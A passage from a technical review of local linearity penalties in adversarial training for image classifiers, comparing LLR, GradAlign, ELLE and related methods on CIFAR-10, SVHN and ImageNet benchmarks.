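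The same tests give less support to the claim that LLR loses unusually little accuracy under stronger attacks. When Croce and Hein switched from the untargeted to the targeted version of one gradient attack, LLR's robust accuracy fell by 2.6 points, compared with 0.9 points for the published TRADES network and 1.8, 2.3 and 3.3 points for three adversarially trained networks.

The RobustBench leaderboard lists AutoAttack results for LLR and other defences from the same period. The CIFAR-10 results below come from a copy of the leaderboard saved in April 2026, when it had 99 entries.

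| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with early stopping (2020) | 85.34% | 53.42% | 65 |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% | 67 |
| LLR (2019) | 86.28% | 52.84% | 69 |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 79 |
| CURE | 83.11% | 38.50% | 87 |

LLR, TRADES and the adversarially trained network from 2020 are within 0.6 points of one another in robust accuracy, though the TRADES figure is for a radius of 0.031, slightly smaller than 8/255. LLR's clean accuracy is 0.9 points higher than the 2020 network's and 1.4 points higher than TRADES's, but the networks have different architectures. Ordinary adversarial training without a linearity penalty, stopped before robust accuracy on unseen images began to fall, was enough for the 2020 network to exceed LLR's robust accuracy within a year.

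LLR's results were among the best published in 2019, but by April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, using 300 million synthetic training images.

The AutoAttack result confirms the measurement of one network. Croce and Hein evidently tested the original, because their clean accuracy matches the published figure to two decimal places. Their result does not show whether other researchers can train an equally good network with LLR, and no one appears to have independently reproduced the ImageNet results.

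Later work sometimes uses the name LLR for a simpler penalty. Conference slides by Abad Rocamora (2024) define it as the linearisation error at a random point within the radius, without the search for the worst point. Results for that version do not test the original method, which relies on that search to find where the loss curves sharply. In 2020, Yang and colleagues trained LLR networks with their own implementation in a wider comparison of clean accuracy, robustness and Lipschitz constants.

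## The 2020 comparison of accuracy, robustness and Lipschitz constants

Yang and colleagues compared a gradient penalty and LLR with adversarial training and TRADES on four image datasets, and measured a local Lipschitz constant for each network. On CIFAR-10, their LLR network had 91.44% clean accuracy, about eight points more than adversarial training, but only 14.58% robust accuracy under the multi-targeted attack. Their broader argument was that accuracy and robustness do not have to conflict, because images from different classes lie far enough apart for a single classifier to achieve both.

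### Separated classes

A dataset is r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. Distance here means the largest difference in any single pixel value, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which is the same quantity that ε limits. If an attacker can only change each image by a distance of less than r, no altered image of one class can be identical to an altered image of another.

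Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between images with different labels, both within the training set and between the test and training sets. As a control, they repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Dataset | ε | Train to train | Test to train | Train to train, random labels | Test to train, random labels |
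|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With the true labels, every distance is more than 2ε, excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels is 0.212 apart, so r is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack radius.

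For any r-separated data, there is a classifier that is always right, even after a perturbation of size r. The proof constructs one by defining fᵢ(x), for each class i, as the distance from x to the nearest image in that class, divided by r. The classifier picks the class with the lowest fᵢ(x).

1. If x belongs to class y, then f_y(x) = 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its value is at least 2.
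2. Moving x by at most r changes each distance by at most r, and so changes each value by at most 1.
3. After the move, the value for the correct class is at most 1 and every other value is at least 1. The answer is still right, except for a possible tie at exactly r.

Each fᵢ has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, or about 9.4 for CIFAR-10. This makes the classifier smooth as well as accurate and robust, so Yang and colleagues then measured Lipschitz constants in real networks.

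### The argument for an inevitable trade-off

Tsipras and co-authors had argued in 2019 that accuracy and robustness may fundamentally conflict. They constructed a two-class problem with one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals the label, +1 or −1, but its sign is occasionally flipped. Each weak feature is a random number whose average is slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

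Suppose the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.02 or −0.02 depending on the label. A weak feature is almost useless alone, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label about 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 can move this mean from 0.02 to −0.02, and its sign is then right only 2.3% of the time. The attack hardly changes the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy. To exceed 95% on clean data, a classifier has to use the weak features, whose averages the attacker can reverse.

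Yang and colleagues replied that this distribution is not r-separated. Its classes overlap. The attack radius also has to be at least twice the size of the weak features' averages, which is large enough to move the centre of one class onto the other. In the image datasets, the distance between classes is at least three times the attack radius.

This reply shows that the example does not prove a trade-off for images, but the measured distances do not rule one out either. A sample from the distribution of Tsipras and co-authors would also look well separated, because the distance between two examples is the largest difference in any single feature, and that tends to be large when there are thousands of features. With 10,000 weak features, two randomly drawn examples will almost always differ by several units in at least one of them, while the attacker can change each by only 0.04.

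Separation shrank in the random-label control, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 both distances were still more than 2ε. The theorem therefore implies that a perfect and robust classifier exists for those randomly labelled images too, although nobody could train a network to predict random labels on images it had not seen. Separation does not guarantee that a network can learn such a classifier from the training images alone.

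Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns every image that could occur in a class, while their measurements cover finite datasets. They therefore do not claim to have proved that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on new images. They also trained networks with the test images included, and some of these were both accurate and robust. This shows that a neural network can represent an accurate and robust function, but not how to find one without the test images.

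Robust classifiers may be hard to learn because there is too little training data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach, 2025) describes a setting in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an exponential amount of data. In experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance.

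### Measuring local Lipschitz constants

For each trained network, Yang and colleagues estimated

L = average over test images x of [ max over x′ within ε of x of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞ ]

where f(x) is the list of class scores. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in all the scores, and the denominator is the largest change in any pixel value. To look for the maximum, they used a procedure like PGD that takes ten steps and tries to increase this ratio instead of the loss.

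This kind of search can miss the steepest direction, so it gives a lower bound on the true average. Better estimates are difficult to get. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* proves that these constants are hard even to approximate, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* notes that the standard estimation methods scale poorly with network size.

Because L adds up the changes in all the scores, the gap between the correct score and a rival can shrink by at most Lε. The earlier condition had 2Lε because it limited each score separately. If L is 30 at some image and ε is 0.031, the gap can shrink by at most 0.93, so the image is safe if its margin is larger than that. The average constant doesn't guarantee safety for individual images, because the constant may be much larger at some of them.

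### Results on CIFAR-10

The networks were Wide-ResNet-40-10s. The PGD attack took 10 steps, and the multi-targeted attack took 20 steps for each wrong class. For TRADES, a higher β puts more emphasis on robustness.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 10-step PGD | Robust, multi-targeted | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.74% | 21.32% | 19.15% | 28.5 |
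| LLR | 91.44% | 22.05% | 14.58% | 94.7 |
| Adversarial | 83.51% | 43.51% | 42.11% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 42.22% | 28.0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 46.05% | 13.1 |

LLR lost only 2.4 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. The gradient penalty lost 13.1, more than adversarial training did, while achieving less than half its robust accuracy. The two penalties therefore do not share a general clean-accuracy advantage. (The gradient penalty here is the finite-difference version of Finlay and Oberman.)

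LLR's clean accuracy does not show a better trade-off either, because its robustness was so low. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network with the weakest setting of TRADES, and it had almost the same clean accuracy and was slightly more robust against a longer attack.

LLR was 0.7 points more robust than the gradient penalty under PGD, but 4.6 points less robust under the stronger multi-targeted attack. Its robust accuracy fell by 7.5 points between the two attacks, compared with 2.2 for the gradient penalty, 1.4 for adversarial training and 2.5 for TRADES with β = 6. The results for this network do not support Qin and colleagues' argument that LLR makes weak attacks more reliable.

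### Equal steepness, different robustness

Yang and colleagues concluded that robust networks need to be locally smooth, and the results in the table broadly support this. Ordinary training gave by far the largest Lipschitz constant and no robustness, while TRADES with β = 6 gave the smallest constant and the most robustness.

The Lipschitz constant is nevertheless a poor predictor of robustness. The gradient-penalised network had almost the same constant as adversarial training and as TRADES with β = 1, but less than half their robust accuracy. This is probably because it had many more images with small margins, since training can lower the penalty by shrinking all the scores. This explanation is an inference from the averages, as the published results don't include margins. The networks may also differ in how evenly the steepness is spread over the images.

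LLR's Lipschitz constant was more than three times that of the gradient penalty, but its robust accuracy under PGD was about the same, so its margins were probably larger.

Etmann's point about confident networks helps to explain how LLR's scores could have stayed so steep. For cross-entropy, the input gradient is

∇ℓ(x) = −Jᵀ(y − p)

where J is the Jacobian of the scores, p is the list of class probabilities, and y is here a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. As p approaches y, the gradient vanishes, however large the entries of J are.

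If the gap between two classes' scores shrinks by 100 per unit of pixel change in the attacker's best direction, a perturbation of size ε = 0.031 reduces it by 3.1.

| | Image with a gap of 8 | Image with a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.0003 | 0.27 |
| Slope of the loss | 0.03 | 27 |
| Gap after the attack | 4.9 | −2.1 |
| Answer after the attack | Right | Wrong |

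The scores are equally steep at both images, but the loss is 800 times steeper at the second. The linearity measure γ is also tiny at the first image, about 0.006, so neither a gradient penalty nor LLR would do much to flatten the scores there. If most training images come to resemble the first, the penalties almost vanish. A test image on which the network is less confident can then have equally steep scores without the large gap that made them harmless at the first image. Adversarial training also uses cross-entropy, but it evaluates the loss after the attack, when a steep network may no longer be confident.

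This kind of saturation is consistent with an LLR network having 100% training accuracy and a Lipschitz constant of 94.7, but this is an inference, because Yang and colleagues did not measure loss gradients or γ for their networks. The results on training images also show that saturation cannot be the whole explanation.

### Training images and test images

The published generalisation gaps can be used to calculate each CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy on its training images. Robust accuracy below is measured against 10-step PGD.

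| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 94.90% | 80.74% | 25.26% | 21.32% |
| LLR | 100.00% | 91.44% | 26.55% | 22.05% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

Adversarial training and TRADES made the networks robust on more than 90% of the training images, but only about half of that robustness carried over to the test images. The penalties had little problem with generalisation because they never made the networks robust on the training images. Yang and colleagues say that some existing methods do not make the network smooth enough and others do not generalise well enough.

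LLR's result on the training images is odd, given what the method penalises. If the network misclassifies an image after an attack, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. By the inequalities in the section on linearity penalties, the loss after an attack is at most 2ℓ(x) + 2γ, so if the clean loss is close to zero, γ must be at least about 0.35. The network misclassified almost three quarters of the training images under PGD, so γ was probably above this level on most of them. That is several times the value of roughly 0.1 that Qin and colleagues had measured in robust networks. Either the weight λ was too small for the penalty to matter, or the inner search missed the points where the loss was far from linear.

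The differences in clean accuracy widened when networks were trained without random crops and flips, a standard way to add variety to training images. The first version of the paper reports this comparison on CIFAR-10. Without crops and flips, clean accuracy fell by 5.2 points with ordinary training, 5.6 with LLR, 9.1 with the gradient penalty and 9.5 with adversarial training. LLR's lead in clean accuracy over adversarial training grew from 7.9 points to 11.8, but its robust accuracy under the multi-targeted attack was only 13.69%, compared with 32.16% for adversarial training.

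The same version includes an extreme case, a synthetic regression problem designed to make adversarial training overfit. With 40 training examples, the mean squared error on clean test data was 0.019 for ordinary training, 0.055 for TRADES with β = 6, 0.224 for LLR and 0.336 for adversarial training. With 30,000 examples, every method had an error of about 0.01. At least in this problem, the extra clean error from robust training is therefore partly due to a shortage of data.

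### Dropout

If poor generalisation causes some of the loss in accuracy, a standard remedy for overfitting should recover some of it. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. They used a rate of 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

The 2020 comparison also included robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra unlabelled images, and a second network then trains on these and the labelled ones using a robust loss. The version in the comparison had only the labelled images, so it did not test the method's main advantage. RobustBench lists 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and co-authors trained with extra unlabelled images.

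Each cell gives the result without dropout and then with it. Robust accuracy is for the multi-targeted attack.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, self-training | 92.39% → 95.19% | 47.58% → 50.37% | 23.2 → 17.6 |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 6 | 91.83% → 93.46% | 52.82% → 58.53% | 5.2 → 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 83.51% → 85.20% | 42.11% → 41.31% | 26.2 → 31.6 |
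| CIFAR-10, self-training | 83.87% → 85.49% | 40.06% → 38.66% | 23.8 → 34.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% → 84.69% | 46.05% → 49.72% | 13.1 → 8.1 |

On SVHN, dropout improved clean accuracy and robustness and lowered the Lipschitz constant. It also cut the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images from 23.9 points to 6.0 for TRADES with β = 6. On CIFAR-10, dropout improved all three measures only for TRADES. With adversarial training and self-training, it raised clean accuracy but slightly reduced robustness and increased the Lipschitz constant.

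The SVHN results weaken the case for LLR. Without dropout, LLR's clean accuracy was 95.48%, 3.0 points higher than adversarial training's, and its robust accuracy was 20.95%. Self-training with dropout came within 0.3 points of LLR's clean accuracy and had more than twice its robust accuracy. The published dropout results do not include LLR or the gradient penalty, so dropout might have improved either of them as well.

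### The other datasets

On Restricted ImageNet, both penalties gave substantial robustness. The radius was 0.005 (about 1.3/255), much smaller than on CIFAR-10, and the images were 64 pixels wide. Robust accuracy in this table is again measured under the multi-targeted attack.

| Training | SVHN, clean | SVHN, robust | SVHN, Lipschitz | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, robust | Restricted ImageNet, Lipschitz |
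|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.85% | 1.06% | 149.8 | 93.47% | 4.21% | 32,228.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 87.80% | 14.59% | 40.8 | 88.51% | 60.61% | 886.8 |
| LLR | 95.48% | 20.95% | 61.6 | 93.44% | 50.21% | 4,795.7 |
| Adversarial | 92.45% | 49.47% | 13.0 | 90.33% | 81.91% | 288.0 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 92.45% | 46.40% | 18.8 | 92.27% | 79.46% | 2,144.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 91.83% | 52.82% | 5.2 | 88.92% | 81.90% | 200.9 |

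LLR again kept nearly all the clean accuracy of ordinary training, and the gradient penalty again lost more of it than adversarial training did. On Restricted ImageNet, LLR nearly matched ordinary training on clean images and raised robust accuracy from 4% to 50%. But TRADES with β = 1 was 29 points more robust than LLR and only 1.2 points less accurate on clean images. Someone who needed those 1.2 points might still prefer LLR, but few applications that require any robustness would justify the tradeoff.

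The Lipschitz constants on Restricted ImageNet also show how much robustness depends on margins. TRADES with β = 1 had a constant more than twice that of the gradient penalty, but its robust accuracy was 19 points higher.

The MNIST results are of little use for comparing clean accuracy, because every method scored between 99.4% and 99.6% on clean images with the larger of two small networks. Under the multi-targeted attack at ε = 0.1, LLR reached 93.76% and the gradient penalty 92.93%, compared with 98.01% for adversarial training and 98.73% for TRADES with β = 6. On the smaller network, a lower Lipschitz constant again did not mean better performance. TRADES with β = 6 had the lowest constant, 2.9 against 8.8 for adversarial training, but it was less accurate on clean images (97.54% against 99.31%) and less robust (93.54% against 97.23%) because its penalty was too strong for such a small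 network.

### How far the LLR figures can be trusted

The LLR network in this comparison was very different from the one Qin and colleagues published. The table compares CIFAR-10 networks trained by Yang and colleagues with earlier published networks, for which Qin and colleagues reported results under the multi-targeted attack.

| Training | Published network, clean | Published network, robust | 2020 comparison, clean | 2020 comparison, robust |
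|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 87.25% | 44.54% | 83.51% | 42.11% |
| TRADES | 84.91% | 52.58% | 84.46% | 46.05% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% | 91.44% | 14.58% |

The networks and training schedules differ, and Qin and colleagues used a much longer version of the attack. The shorter attack used in 2020 should have made those networks look more robust. Their robust accuracy was lower than that of the published networks, by 2.4 points for adversarial training and 6.5 points for TRADES, but by 38 points for LLR.

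Yang and colleagues used their own implementation of LLR and do not report λ or μ for the image datasets. They also do not give the weight of the gradient penalty, and the network they trained with it was only about half as robust as the one Finlay and Oberman reported. They describe the CIFAR-10 network only as a standard wide residual network, which normally uses ReLU instead of the softplus that Qin and colleagues chose. If the 2020 networks used ReLU, the penalty would have been harder to optimise.

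The 2020 network's problems may have come from a penalty that was too weak or an inner search that was too poor. Its clean and robust accuracy both lie between those that Qin and colleagues got in the original experiments with one and two search steps, using only the γ penalty. LLR also did not work well on SVHN at the learning rate that suited the other methods, so Yang and colleagues reduced the rate tenfold.

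The networks for all the methods were trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that usually improves generalisation. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reported that weight decay reduced all the generalisation errors it examined, so its absence may have widened the gaps between training and test accuracy. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that such neglected settings can change results enough for researchers to credit or blame the wrong method. It retrained TRADES with better settings and reported the best AutoAttack result at the time.

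Each result also comes from a single training run. The paper reports two sets of figures for adversarial training on SVHN without dropout, presumably from two runs. Clean accuracy (92.45% and 91.68%) and robust accuracy (49.47% and 49.22%) were similar, but the Lipschitz constants were 13.0 and 16.5, and the gaps between training and test PGD accuracy were 17.4 and 25.7 points. Small differences between methods in Lipschitz constant or generalisation gap therefore mean little, although run-to-run variation this large could not explain LLR's 38-point shortfall.

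The original LLR comparison had the opposite weakness. A NeurIPS reviewer noted in a published report that well-trained TRADES networks usually had clean accuracies of 84% to 85%, whereas Qin and colleagues reported 87% to 88%. The reviewer suspected that they had not tuned TRADES for the greatest robustness. The 2020 comparison, which Hongyang Zhang, the developer of TRADES, co-wrote, reported 84.46%, within the reviewer's range. Both teams seem to have trained the method they knew best more successfully than its rivals.

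The two versions of the 2020 paper interpret LLR differently, although they report the same CIFAR-10 results for it. The first version presented LLR as a promising compromise that improved robustness and local smoothness while keeping clean accuracy high, and suggested combining it with adversarial training or TRADES. The final version emphasises that adversarial training, self-training and TRADES produce the smoothest and most robust networks. Both descriptions fit the measurements, because LLR's Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10 was less than a quarter of that from ordinary training but more than three times that from adversarial training.

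## Linearity penalties in fast adversarial training, 2020 to the present

Yang and colleagues had suggested combining LLR with adversarial training. The linearity penalties that followed are indeed added to training on attacked images. Qin and colleagues wanted to replace adversarial training, but these newer penalties have the narrower purpose of repairing its fastest form, in which each attack takes a single gradient step.

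### Why single-step training collapses

FGSM training makes each adversarial example with a single gradient step, so an update takes two forward and two backward passes, compared with eleven of each for ten-step PGD. That step reliably finds the highest-loss point within the perturbation radius only when the loss is close to linear there.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. At first the single step worked well, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, in a sudden failure called catastrophic overfitting, test accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

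The loss stopped being locally linear at the same time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradients at an image and at a random point within the radius. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch during the collapse.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied the shape of the loss along the attack direction by using FGSM steps of different lengths to attack a network that had collapsed during FGSM training. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The loss therefore rises close to the image and falls again further out, where the training attack lands. For example, if the loss climbs from 0.1 to 3 and returns to 0.1 at the full radius, the training loss on the attacked image is only 0.1, but PGD can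 stop at the peak.

Wong and co-authors had proposed an earlier remedy in 2020, starting the FGSM step from a random point. On CIFAR-10 this worked for perturbations of up to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. They thought the random start helped by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found evidence against this. When they restricted ten-step PGD to perturbations that change every pixel by exactly ε, the trained networks were as robust as with ordinary PGD (50.64% against 50.48%). Plain FGSM with a shorter step of 7/255 and early stopping reached 45.35%, close to the 45.60% with a random start. They concluded that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

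*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation of the collapse, comparing it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern. On this account, single-step attacks use such a narrow range of directions that the network overfits to the perturbation itself. This explanation is compatible with the loss becoming non-linear, since a network that handles only one kind of perturbation well can have a high loss everywhere else within the radius.

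### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds the misalignment of the gradients to the FGSM training loss:

ℓ(x + δ_FGSM) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ) ]

Here η is a random perturbation, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients. If the gradient is (1, 0) at the image and (0, 1) at the random point, the penalty is λ. If the gradient at the random point is instead (5, 0), the penalty is zero, even though the loss is not linear. LLR would penalise this nonlinearity, which does little harm to FGSM because FGSM depends only on the gradient's direction.

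GradAlign needs no search for a worst point, but its penalty contains input gradients, so training requires double backpropagation. On average, this made training take three times as long as with plain FGSM.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs. Each network was tested at the radius used in its training, with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
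|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 2 steps + GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

At a radius of 16/255, only GradAlign kept single-step training from collapsing. Two-step PGD also failed in some runs, and GradAlign prevented this too. At radii up to about 6/255, all the methods performed almost equally well.

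The case for GradAlign is weaker at 8/255, the usual radius. Two-step PGD was slightly more accurate than GradAlign on both clean and attacked images, and it should also be faster, since it takes about one and a half times as many passes as FGSM training. GradAlign gained 1.7 points of robust accuracy over the random start under AutoAttack (44.54% against 42.80%) but lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose λ using test-set results, which may make GradAlign look slightly better than it is.

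On SVHN, GradAlign prevented the collapse but left a larger gap to ten-step PGD. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 42.08%, ten points below that of PGD, and its clean accuracy was only 0.4 points higher.

### ELLE

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, removed the need for double backpropagation. Their method, ELLE, tests linearity with loss values alone. If a function is linear, its value at any point on the line between two others is the matching weighted average of their values. For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

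1. Make the usual FGSM example at radius ε.
2. Draw two random points, a and b, within ε of the image.
3. Draw a random number α between 0 and 1, and take the point between them, c = (1 − α)a + αb.
4. Compute the loss at all three points and the squared gap E = [ ℓ(c) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b) ]².
5. Add λE to the loss on the FGSM example and update the weights.

The one-pixel losses from the section on linearity penalties show what this measures. Take a = −0.03, b = 0.03 and α = 0.5, so that c is the original image. For loss A, 2u, the gap is zero. For loss B, 0.1u + 1000u², the loss is 0 at c, but the average of the losses at a and b is 0.9, so E is 0.81. More generally, if the loss is smooth and the points are close together, the gap before squaring has a size of about

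½ · α(1 − α) · |(a − b)ᵀH(a − b)|

where H is the Hessian. ELLE therefore penalises curvature along a random direction without computing any second derivatives.

ELLE's penalty contains no input gradients, so ordinary backpropagation is enough to update the weights. FGSM needs one input gradient to make the attacked image, but training treats the perturbation as a constant. ELLE adds a forward and backward pass on three more points. On CIFAR-10, training took 6.29 minutes with ELLE, 5.06 with plain FGSM and 15.89 with GradAlign. Even if each extra point counts as a full forward and backward pass, ELLE needs five such passes per update, fewer than half as many as ten-step PGD. Its main drawback is that the extra points take up memory.

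The adaptive version, ELLE-A, applies the penalty only when the loss starts to become locally nonlinear. The weight λ starts at zero. If the latest value of E is more than two standard deviations above the average of all past values, λ jumps to its maximum (4,000 on CIFAR-10). Otherwise, λ shrinks by 1% at each update. The jumps became more frequent as the training radius increased.

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the same small residual network trained for 30 epochs in each case. The LLR row is for the simplified version mentioned earlier, which measures the linearisation error at one random point.

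| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, random point | 75.02% | 42.18% | 42.81% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 77.74% | 43.60% | 52.49% | 18.25% |
| GradAlign | 80.50% | 44.66% | 44.35% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 80.13% | 42.78% | 59.73% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 79.81% | 44.32% | 59.21% | 18.03% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.11% | 46.95% | 59.64% | 24.77% |

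At 8/255, ELLE-A roughly matched GradAlign and took 40% as long. At 16/255, ELLE was as robust as CURE and 7.2 points more accurate on clean images. GradAlign's clean accuracy at that radius varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found GradAlign hard to tune. At a perturbation size of 26/255, only one of the seven values of λ they tried avoided both catastrophic overfitting and collapse to a constant network, which makes the same prediction for every image. In such a network the loss is flat, but its gradients are so close to zero that their directions are arbitrary, so the GradAlign penalty rose to 1, its value for perpendicular gradients. ELLE's gap correctly fell to zero.

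### How these penalties differ from LLR

| | LLR | GradAlign | ELLE and ELLE-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it measures the violation | Between the image and the worst point found | Between the image and one random point | Among three random points |
| Search for the worst point | Yes, usually 2 to 15 steps | No | No |
| Extra passes | One forward and backward pass per search step, then double backpropagation | One more input gradient, then double backpropagation | Three more points, ordinary backpropagation |
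| Trains on attacked images | No | Yes, FGSM | Yes, FGSM |

Random points are enough to detect catastrophic overfitting because the collapse changes the loss throughout the region around an image. But they are a poor substitute for an attack, since a random direction is rarely close to the most harmful one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this by training on SVHN with ELLE's penalty and only clean images. At 12/255, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 5.07%, compared with 32.17% when they also trained on FGSM examples. LLR can work without attacked images because its inner search looks for a harmful point.

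### Noise, abnormal examples and adaptive steps

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and co-authors published in 2022, stabilises single-step training without a linearity penalty. It adds stronger random noise to the image before the FGSM step, does not clip the result back to the permitted radius, and takes about as long as plain FGSM. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM reached 44.81% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 20.59% at 16/255, slightly more than ELLE-A or GradAlign at both radii. Its clean accuracy at 16/255 was 61.24%, also higher than ELLE's.

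The penalty becomes more useful at large radii and in long training runs. With a wide network trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM did better than ELLE at 8/255 (41.86% against 39.41% under 20-step PGD), but ELLE did better at 16/255 (18.82% against 13.75%) and at 26/255, where it kept 14.25% and N-FGSM fell to zero. The two methods can also be combined, and on SVHN at 12/255, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised AutoAttack accuracy from 21.18% to 26.35%. Some of the gains at the largest radii mean little in practice, because a CIFAR-10 network that predicts the same class for every image has 10% robust accuracy.

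Another penalty, AAER, targets attacked images whose loss is lower than the original's. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse. They also violate local linearity. For a full FGSM step from the image, the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, so if the loss falls, the approximation error exceeds the predicted rise. AAER penalises changes in these examples during training, with little extra computation.

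SORA uses curvature to set the length of the attack step instead of adding a penalty. It compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction before and after the step. If the loss is quadratic and the slope has halved, the peak is two step lengths from the starting point. If the slope has changed sign, the step has gone past the peak and the next one should be shorter. Training already computes both gradients, so the comparison adds almost no computation, but SORA applies the result to the next batch of images instead of the current one.

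Teymourian and colleagues compared these methods at 8/255 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and PathMNIST, a set of small medical images.

| Training | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 49.38% | 15.52% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| AAER | 48.26% | 17.18% | 81.43% | 1.89% |
| SORA | 57.26% | 18.56% | 84.88% | 35.54% |

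N-FGSM and AAER had almost no robustness on PathMNIST, so a method that avoids collapse on CIFAR-10 may still collapse on other datasets. ELLE stayed robust on the medical images, but Teymourian and colleagues criticise how much computation it needs. They used the same settings for SORA throughout and the best published settings for the other methods, so some of SORA's lead on ImageNet-100 may come from tuning. On CIFAR-10, SORA used its maximum step almost all the time, which suggests that measuring the curvature matters little there.

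### Clean accuracy at equal robustness

None of these results shows a linearity penalty beating multi-step adversarial training on clean accuracy at equal robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ELLE-A was 0.7 points more accurate than ten-step PGD on clean images but 2.6 points less robust under AutoAttack. At 16/255, it was 0.4 points less accurate and 6.7 points less robust.

The penalties also add little when training would not have collapsed without them. Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD at 8/255 slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, FGSM training did not collapse, and adding GradAlign changed robust accuracy from 30.6% to 30.5% and clean accuracy from 56.9% to 57.8%, a small gain given how much it slows training. Adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM on ImageNet at 2/255 lowered both clean and robust accuracy by more than two percentage points.

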